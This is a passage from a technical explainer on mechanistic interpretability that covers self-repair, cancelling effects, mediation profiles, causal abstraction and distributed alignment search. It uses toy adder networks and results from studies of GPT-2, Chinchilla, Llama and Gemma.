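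The method is less convincing elsewhere. In twelve tests covering four kinds of mechanism, the ranking agreed with the measured repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the heads labelled "backup heads" behave in different ways. Three of the eight, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, had about the same effect with or without the three main heads. L10H2's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 without the main heads. L11H2 normally lowers the right name's lead by 0.36, but raised it by 0.24, also without them. Gong and colleagues measured the total growth for all eight heads, so their result doesn't show that each one acts as a backup.

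Self-repair also occurs in models other than GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla as it completed 1,209 factual statements. When they replaced the output of an attention layer in the middle of the model, later layers made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Some of this compensation came from another attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late layers that normally lower the score of the model's top answer and now lowered it less.

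Self-repair must have at least one cause other than dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. Dropout had been suggested as a cause, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it. They conjecture that training may occasionally break parts of a network even without dropout.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found the same two kinds of repair in the indirect object task. When the main heads are missing, backup heads attend more to the right name and copy it. L10H7 and another head, L11H10, attend to that name less and so suppress it less. These two heads account for 39% of the self-repair.

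The repair is usually incomplete. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B, a small open model, but removing those heads still had a small, noticeable effect. If later layers make up for 70% of a loss, as in Chinchilla, an ablation still shows the other 30%. A component with a small effect may be much more important than it looks, so its effect is worth measuring again with the suspected backups frozen.

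The effect of a group of components can also reverse. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 118 heads outside the indirect object circuit lowered the correct name's lead by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. As a result, ablating every head lowered the lead less than ablating the circuit alone.

### Effects that cancel

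Cancellation can hide an effect even in a linear network. Let H1 = x1 + x2, H2 = x3 − x2 and y = H1 + H2. For inputs (1, 3, 5), H1 is 4, H2 is 2 and y is 6. Raising x2 from 3 to 5 raises H1 to 6 and lowers H2 to 0, so y is still 6.

The total effect of x2 is zero, but patching H1 alone raises the output to 8 and patching H2 alone lowers it to 4, so the indirect effects are +2 and −2. Researchers often choose prompt pairs with a large total effect because otherwise there seems to be nothing to explain, so they would not test this pair.

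Percentages of the total effect are undefined here because the total is zero. They are also misleading when the cancellation is nearly complete. If H2 were x3 − 0.9 × x2, the total effect would be 0.2, and H1 would carry 1,000% of it and H2 −900%. Reporting the effects themselves is safer.

Two routes can also cancel after they leave a neuron. Suppose H feeds two later neurons equally, and the output is the first minus the second. Patching H then never changes the output, just as patching H3 in the adder didn't, although H's outgoing weights aren't zero. Path patching can find these routes by sending the new value of H to only one later component while all the others still receive the old value. If the new value is higher by 3, patching the path through the first neuron raises the output by 3, and patching the path through the second lowers it by 3.

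Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching to distinguish two arrangements that look the same in ordinary patching. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B takes A's signal as input and strengthens or cancels it. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second arrangement.

In trained models, the cancellation is usually partial. Some late layers of Chinchilla push down the leading answer, which undoes some of what earlier layers contribute. Attention head L10H7 does something similar in GPT-2 small. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such components make it hard to judge how complete a circuit is. A researcher who finds half of the helpful components but leaves out all the harmful ones may think she has explained the model's whole performance.

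### When effects don't carry through a chain

Even if A affects B and B affects C, A may not affect C. Mueller shows this with another of Hall's examples, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved his life. But the boulder didn't save his life, since he would also have survived if it had never moved.

We can treat ducking as the mediator and count survival as 1 and death as 0:

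| | He ducks | He doesn't duck |
|---|---|---|
| **The boulder rolls** | 1 | 0 |
| **No boulder** | 1 | 1 |

He ducks if there is a boulder and doesn't if there isn't, so the total effect of the boulder on his survival is 1 − 1 = 0. Making him duck when there is no boulder has no effect, but stopping him from ducking when the boulder rolls kills him. The interaction term is 1 + 1 − 1 − 0 = 1, because ducking matters only when there is a boulder. An experimenter who made him duck only on days with no boulder would wrongly conclude that ducking never matters.

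Effects also fail to carry through in the cancelling network. Changing x2 changes H1, and changing H1 changes the output, but changing x2 does not change the output. Mueller describes conditions under which an effect of A on B and an effect of B on C do guarantee an effect of A on C. For example, it is enough that B lies on every path from A to C and that A can set B to any of its values. A single neuron in a language model will rarely meet these conditions, because so many other neurons operate in parallel with it. The whole residual stream might meet them, but it is too large and mixed to interpret.

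As a result, researchers who keep only the components that change the final output can miss how a model builds the quantities it uses. Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. An earlier study of how the model continues numbered lists had used features, which are patterns of activation that are often easier to interpret than single neurons. The study found a feature in the fourth layer that promoted the next item in a sequence, but found nothing that fed into it.

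Mueller repeated the search, this time measuring the feature's activation instead of the score for the next number. He found a chain of earlier features that detected particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. He also found that the feature he was measuring responded mainly to numbers, although the earlier study had described it as promoting the next item in sequences more generally.

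This is only one case, and Mueller labelled the features by hand. But whenever a component seems to have no effect on the output, we can run the same test by patching it and measuring the effect on a later component that we already know is important. For instance, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest measuring how strongly a name-copying head attends to the right name.

The disadvantage is that the number of components grows quickly. Mueller's search also found features that respond to numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the example texts more than how the model counts. He suggests using more varied examples to filter these out. An engineer editing or shrinking a model may need only the components that change the final output, but someone predicting how it will behave on new inputs should also include some that affect only later components.

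## What can be concluded about a neuron's role

To predict how a network will behave on new inputs, we need to know what its neurons compute. We can't infer this from an indirect effect, because many different computations produce the same effect for the same change of input.

Suppose we are studying an unknown neuron N in a network that adds three numbers. One other neuron supplies whatever N leaves out, and the output is the sum of the two. The table lists three of the possibilities, with the effects through N starting from (1, 3, 5):

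| N computes | The other neuron computes | x1 from 1 to 4 | x2 from 3 to 5 | x3 from 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2 + x3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 + x2 | x3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| x1 − x2 | 2 × x2 + x3 | 3 | −2 | 0 |

If we vary only x1, its whole effect passes through N in every row, so trying more values of x1 doesn't separate the three hypotheses. This is underdetermination, where several hypotheses fit the evidence equally well. Changing x2 separates them, because the effect is then 0, 2 or −2.

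N's activation on a single input doesn't show which variables N depends on. An activation of 4 on (1, 3, 5) fits x1 + x2, but it also fits x1 + 3, with the other neuron compensating for the constant. We still have to change x2 to find out whether the 3 comes from x2.

For a linear neuron, one contrast per input is enough to find all the weights. For a nonlinear neuron, it may be necessary to change several inputs at once. Suppose N computes x1 + x2 + (x1 − 1) × (x2 − 3), and the starting input is (1, 3, 5). Changing only x1 or only x2 leaves one of the brackets at zero, so N gives the same output as x1 + x2. If x1 changes to 4 and x2 to 5 together, N is 15, while x1 + x2 is 9. Contrasts can rule out particular alternatives, but no short list of contrasts rules out every other function that a nonlinear neuron might compute.

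### A profile across variables

It is safer to describe a neuron's role as a profile, which records how much of each variable's effect passes through the neuron and includes the variables whose effect it should not carry. The claim that H1 in our original adder holds the sum of the first two numbers makes three predictions:

- The full effect of x1, and of x2, passes through H1.
- None of the effect of x3 does.
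- Raising x1 and lowering x2 by the same amount has no effect through H1.

The test of x3 is necessary because a neuron that adds all three numbers passes the tests of x1 and x2 and fails only the test of x3. It is easy to skip because no effect is expected. The last prediction rules out the neuron with the extra product. Changing the inputs from (1, 3, 5) to (4, 0, 5) leaves x1 + x2 at 4 but changes that neuron's value from 4 to −5.

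If a neuron tracks grammatical number, replacing "key" with "keys" should have an effect through it, and replacing "key" with "door" should not. The lack of an effect counts as evidence only after we have checked for backup routes and cancellation. A neuron's profile of effects also covers only the variables that someone thought to test.

A single entry in the profile, even one of 100%, supports fewer conclusions than it seems to. N completely mediates the effect of x1 in all three rows of the table, since the indirect effect equals the total effect each time, so complete mediation is compatible with very different computations. The hidden layer as a whole also completely mediates the effect of every input, which shows only that information must pass through that layer to reach the output.

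A neuron can completely mediate an effect without being the only mediator. In an OR structure, where either of two causes is enough to produce the effect, each cause completely mediates the effect of a change that activates both.

The Stanford AI Lab describes mediation analysis as a test of a very simple algorithm in which the input affects the mediator and the mediator affects the output. This algorithm doesn't specify what the mediator computes, so we need a more detailed one to test a claim about the computation.

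### Predicting the output of a swap

In causal abstraction, the researcher first writes down the algorithm she thinks the network follows. For the adder, the algorithm might compute S = x1 + x2 and then output S + x3. She pairs S with a neuron and chooses two inputs, a base and a source. She runs the algorithm on the base but gives S the value it has on the source. Then she runs the network on the base, gives the neuron the value it has on the source, and compares the two outputs.

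With (1, 3, 5) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the algorithm predicts 9 + 5 = 14. The network gives 14 if N computes x1 + x2, 12 if N computes x1, and 10 if N computes x1 − x2. One swap is enough to distinguish these three possibilities because x1 and x2 both differ between the inputs and the algorithm predicts an exact output.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the two outputs match:

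**Accuracy = (swaps in which the network's output equals the algorithm's) / (all swaps tested)**

The result depends heavily on which pairs the researcher tests. These are the scores of four neurons against the hypothesis that they hold x1 + x2, when all the numbers are digits from 0 to 9:

| The neuron computes | Random pairs | Only x1 differs | Only x3 differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
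| x1 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| x1 − x2 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| anything, with no route to the output | 6.7% | 0% | 100% |

A neuron that computes x1 passes the test on a random pair only if x2 is the same in both inputs, which happens one time in ten. The disconnected neuron passes when the swap shouldn't change the output. It gets a perfect score when only x3 differs, because swapping its value never changes the output. A good test therefore has to include both swaps that should change the output and swaps that should not.

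The networks in the second and third rows add every triple of numbers correctly but fail nine in ten random swaps. The Stanford AI Lab recommends the measure because a network can have perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs without following the algorithm we hoped it had learned, and it may then behave unsystematically on unfamiliar inputs.

If the outputs match for all pairs of inputs, the neuron plays the same causal role in the network as the variable does in the algorithm. With three digits there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs, so we could test the adder completely. Nobody can test a language model completely, so researchers have to sample pairs, and they should choose ones on which the rival hypotheses predict different outputs.

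### When the neuron is the wrong unit

All of this assumes that some neuron corresponds to the variable. But a network can keep two quantities perfectly separate without giving either of them its own neuron. Suppose we mix the adder's two working neurons, H1 = x1 + x2 and H2 = x3, into two new ones:

- G1 = 0.6 × H1 + 0.8 × H2
- G2 = 0.8 × H1 − 0.6 × H2
- output y = 1.4 × G1 + 0.2 × G2

Geometrically, this rotates the hidden layer and flips one of its axes. The network still adds correctly. On (1, 3, 5), G1 is 6.4, G2 is 0.2 and the output is 8.96 + 0.04 = 9. But the effects now look like this:

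| What changes | Total effect | Through G1 | Through G2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, from 1 to 4 | 3 | 2.52 | 0.48 |
| x2, from 3 to 5 | 2 | 1.68 | 0.32 |
| x3, from 5 to 6 | 1 | 1.12 | −0.12 |

Both neurons carry part of the effect of every input, but the network still keeps the third number separate from the other two, because 0.6 × G1 + 0.8 × G2 always equals x1 + x2. Someone who looked only at single neurons could conclude the opposite. A weighted combination of neurons like this one is called a direction, because it corresponds to a direction in the space whose axes are the neurons.

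We can patch a direction much as we patch a neuron. We compute its value on both inputs, then shift the activations along the direction until it has the new value, leaving everything at right angles to it unchanged. With p for the old value, p' for the new one and v for the direction, scaled to length 1:

**New activations = old activations + (p' − p) × v**

Here v is (0.6, 0.8). Between (1, 3, 5) and (4, 5, 6), the direction's value rises from 4 to 9, so we add 5 × 0.6 = 3 to G1 and 5 × 0.8 = 4 to G2. They become 9.4 and 4.2, and the output is 14, as the algorithm predicts. If we patch G1 alone, the output is 14.32, which matches no algorithm that works with whole numbers.

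Geiger and colleagues trace the difficulty to the standard definition of an intervention, which replaces a variable's whole mechanism. Overwriting G1 therefore disturbs both quantities mixed into it. To address this, they extend the theory to interventions that modify a mechanism and keep part of its old value. Under certain conditions, these are equivalent to ordinary interventions on a translated set of variables. In our network, the translation turns G1 and G2 back into H1 and H2.

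We know the right direction here because we did the mixing ourselves. In a trained network, researchers have to search for it, often with distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS starts from random directions and adjusts them by training until swaps along them give the outputs the algorithm predicts.

### Tests of effect and isolation

Researchers can use benchmarks to compare directions with neurons on the same task. RAVEL, which Jing Huang and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of a thing, such as a city's country, from its other attributes, such as its continent and language. Suppose we copy the model's representation of the country from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. The model should now answer Japan when asked for the country, but still answer Europe for the continent and French for the language.

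A year later, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, included part of RAVEL in a larger benchmark. They warn that carelessly chosen input pairs can leave out crucial cases, and they designed the pairs for each task to avoid this. For multiple-choice questions, the variables they test are the position of the right answer in the list and the letter the model gives. In some pairs, the two questions differ in both their letters and the position of the right answer. Suppose the base question has the options A to D, and the right answer in the source question is third in the list and has the letter S. Swapping only the position should produce C, the third letter of the base question, while swapping the answer letter should produce S.

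In Gemma-2 2B, replacing all the activations at one token produced the expected letter in 100% of cases at the best layer. The same swap produced the expected result for the place in only 69% of cases, because it changed both variables at once. Swapping only a chosen subset of neurons raised this to 76%, and DAS raised it to 96%. The model largely separates the two variables, but a researcher who worked with neurons alone would have missed much of that separation.

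Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used the same benchmark. Only one team entered the part about variables. Its two methods extend DAS by adding nonlinear functions during training. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1 8B, in percent, at whichever layer gave the best result:

| What the researchers swapped | Continent | Country | Language | Carried 1 |
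|---|---|---|---|---|
| all the activations | 62 | 53 | 57 | 45 |
| a chosen set of neurons | 80 | 59 | 64 | 58 |
| features from a sparse autoencoder | 72 | 57 | 57 | 55 |
| directions found by DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 | 65 |
| simpler nonlinear method | 89 | 79 | 79 | 65 |
| more flexible nonlinear method | 89 | 78 | 79 | not tested |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of them zero on any one input. In this test, the features did no better than neurons. Mueller and colleagues had found the same across their benchmark.

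The last column comes from two-digit addition, where the proposed algorithm carries a 1 if the last digits add up to ten or more. Adding 17 and 25 requires a carried 1, but adding 30 and 47 doesn't, so replacing the first problem's carry with the second's should give 32 instead of 42. Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of success in Llama and none in Gemma-2.

A low score is hard to interpret. The researchers may have looked in the wrong place or used a method that can't pick out the variable, or the model may add numbers without carrying a 1. A high score is easier to interpret, but only if the search could not have produced it by itself. Arad and colleagues caution that very flexible methods can locate almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have. The simpler nonlinear method did not improve on DAS for the carried 1, so it can't find just any variable. The team never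 tried its more flexible method on the carried 1, although that comparison would have been more informative.

### Finding a mediator the network does not use

Even a single straight direction can mislead. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, demonstrate this with a network that simply outputs its input, x. It has three hidden neurons:

| Neuron | Its value | Its outgoing weight |
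|---|---|---|
| first | x | 0 |
| second | always 0 | −2 |
| third | x | 1 |

Only the third neuron mediates the effect of x on the output. The first can't affect the output and the second never responds to x, so neither has an indirect effect.

We can also patch the direction that increases the first neuron and decreases the second by equal amounts. If the network runs on 1 and we patch this direction from a run on 5, the first neuron goes from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to −2. The output becomes (−2) × (−2) + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. Although neither neuron mediates any of the input's effect on its own, this direction mediates all of it and would score 100% on every swap test.

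Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron disconnected and the second dormant. The difference between the inputs comes from the disconnected neuron, and the patch moves that difference into the dormant neuron, which then affects the output.

Our adder contains such a pair. H3 equals x1 − x3 but has an outgoing weight of zero, and H4 always equals 10. If we patch the direction that combines them equally while x1 goes from 1 to 4, H4 rises to 11.5 and the output rises from 9 to 10.5, so the direction appears to mediate half of the effect of x1.

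To see whether this happens in a trained model, Makelov and colleagues returned to GPT-2 small and the indirect object task. They used DAS to look for a direction that carries the order of the two names. They searched in two places. One was the residual stream after layer 8. The other was the layer's MLP, the part of a layer that consists of ordinary neurons instead of attention heads, which earlier work on this task had not found to be important. The numbers show how much of the right name's lead each patch removed:

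| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| all the activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| the direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

A value above 100% means that the model on average came to prefer the other name, and a negative value means that the right name's lead grew. (In the residual stream, "disconnected" means invisible to the heads that copy a name to the output.)

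Patching the direction in the MLP removed almost half of the lead, though patching the whole MLP removed none of it. This mismatch is weak evidence on its own, because the effects of different parts of a layer can cancel out. The last row gives better evidence. Removing a part that provably can't affect the output should change nothing, but it eliminated most of the effect in the MLP, while most of the effect in the residual stream remained.

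In another experiment that supports this conclusion, Makelov and colleagues gave the MLP random weights, trained a direction in it and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This lowered the right name's lead even more than the original direction had. A layer with random weights can't have learned anything about the order of names, so the search succeeded because of where the layer sits in the network, not what it computes.

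Patching the direction really does change the output, so by the formula the direction has an indirect effect. The illusion is that the network also uses the direction when nobody is patching it. Activation patching is appealing partly because it sets a component only to values that the component really takes. A patch along a direction guarantees this for the direction as a whole but not for the neurons that make it up. In the small network, the patch sets the second neuron to −2, a value that no input can give it.

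In the rotated adder, by contrast, the patched values of G1 and G2, 9.4 and 4.2, are exactly their activations on the input (4, 5, 5). If patched activations match those on some real input, we have more reason to think that the network works this way without patching.

Whether a direction is "dormant" also depends on the prompts in the experiment. A direction that never varies across prompts about people giving each other drinks may well vary, and affect the model's output, on other prompts.

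Makelov and colleagues think researchers can keep patching directions, but recommend searching for them in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where no parallel route can carry the signal past the patch, and checking more than the final output. They also measured which components write to the residual-stream direction in ordinary runs. Only the heads that keep the model from copying the repeated name wrote different values for the two orders of names, as we would expect from the earlier account of the circuit.

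### From one format to another

A genuine mediator may have an effect in only one kind of prompt. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, looked for attention heads that determine which task a model performs when the prompt gives only examples. A clean prompt might be "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", with the answer "dirty". In the corrupted version, "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", the examples share no relation. They patched each head's average output on clean prompts into the corrupted run and measured how much the probability of "dirty" rose.

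They did this for seven relations, such as opposites and plurals, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice in English. In Llama 3.1 70B, only three heads were among the ten with the largest effects in all three formats. Six of the top ten heads for multiple choice were not in the top ten for either of the other formats. A head's rank in one format is therefore a poor guide to its rank in another, although part of the difference arises because multiple choice also requires the model to pick a letter.

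Opiełka and colleagues also patched heads from one format into another:

| From | Into | Largest effect of any head | Heads in the top 5 that were also in the overall top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| open, French | open, English | 0.41 | 4 |
| multiple choice | open, English | 0.23 | 3 |
| open, English | open, French | 0.22 | 4 |
| multiple choice | open, French | 0.12 | 4 |
| open, English | multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 |
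| open, French | multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 |

The effects are increases in the probability of the right answer, so 1 would be an increase from 0 to 100%. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the same heads drive the task in every format. The first four rows support this, but the last two give it little support. When the corrupted prompt was multiple choice, no head from an open question raised the probability by more than two percentage points.

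Even the three heads that have an effect in both open and multiple-choice questions produce different outputs in each. For the same relation, their outputs in the two formats were nearly at right angles. They seem to encode something like "opposites, in multiple choice" instead of "opposites".

Other heads encode the relation in much the same way in every format. In each of the four models that Opiełka and colleagues tested, the five heads that did this best did not overlap with the five that had the largest indirect effects. Patching them did not restore performance on the task. They resemble H3 in the adder, which encodes x1 without mediating its effect.

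The resemblance is imperfect because these heads can affect the output under other conditions. Opiełka and colleagues gave the model prompts that mixed two tasks, opposites and translation into French, and added a strengthened copy of the heads' combined output. In one example, the model initially gave "sweet" a 2% probability as the opposite of "salty". A copy taken from open questions in English raised that probability by 49 percentage points, and one taken from multiple-choice questions raised it by 35. With the heads that have large indirect effects, the copy from open English questions raised "sweet" by 56 points, but the copy from multiple-choice questions mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket.

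Adding a strengthened copy measures an effect of these heads, not the effect that the task has through them. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the heads can boost a task already in the prompt but can't introduce a missing one. The experiments also don't rule out that the heads belong to a backup circuit.

### Inputs that never come apart

An account of a model's mechanism can score perfectly on the inputs a researcher has tested and still be wrong. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a forum post, considers a model with two inputs that are always equal, where only the first affects the output. The post shows that an algorithm in which the second input determines the output also counts as a valid abstraction of the model, because it gives the right result under every intervention that the definition requires. That algorithm fails when the two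 inputs differ.

We can reproduce a version of the puzzle in the adder. Suppose we test it only on inputs where x1 equals x2, and propose that H1 doubles the first number. Swapping H1 from (4, 4, 6) into (1, 1, 5) gives 8 + 5 = 13, as this algorithm predicts, and every other swap between such inputs also matches the algorithm. But if we take H1 from (4, 5, 6), the network gives 14, while the algorithm still predicts 13.

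One commenter replied that every causal model depends on assumptions about its inputs. For any abstraction that works on a given set of inputs, someone can construct a network that behaves the same way on that set but differently on an input outside it. The author agreed but considered this separate from the complaint, which was that the abstraction misdescribes the mechanism even on the inputs where all its predictions are right.

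Another commenter proposed adding the condition "x1 = x2" to the explanation, arguing that networks learn shortcuts that work only on typical inputs and that we want to be able to describe those shortcuts. The author agreed that the condition would make the predictions correct, but not that it would make the explanation good.

The post describes the mechanism correctly, but its definition considers only interventions on the variables between input and output. An experimenter can also change one input at a time, which resolves the puzzle by showing that the second input has no effect. The network can be run on an input such as (0, 1) even if that input would never occur in use.

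In language, it can be hard to notice that two variables always coincide. In the usual prompts for the indirect object task, the name that appears twice is also the name of the person who gives the drink. A head that tracks the giver would therefore pass the same tests as a head that tracks the repeated name. A prompt such as "John and Mary went to the store. Mary got a drink from" distinguishes the two heads, because the repeated name belongs to the person who receives the drink. Until someone has run such prompts, the claim that a head tracks the repeated name holds only for prompts in which the giver's name is repeated.
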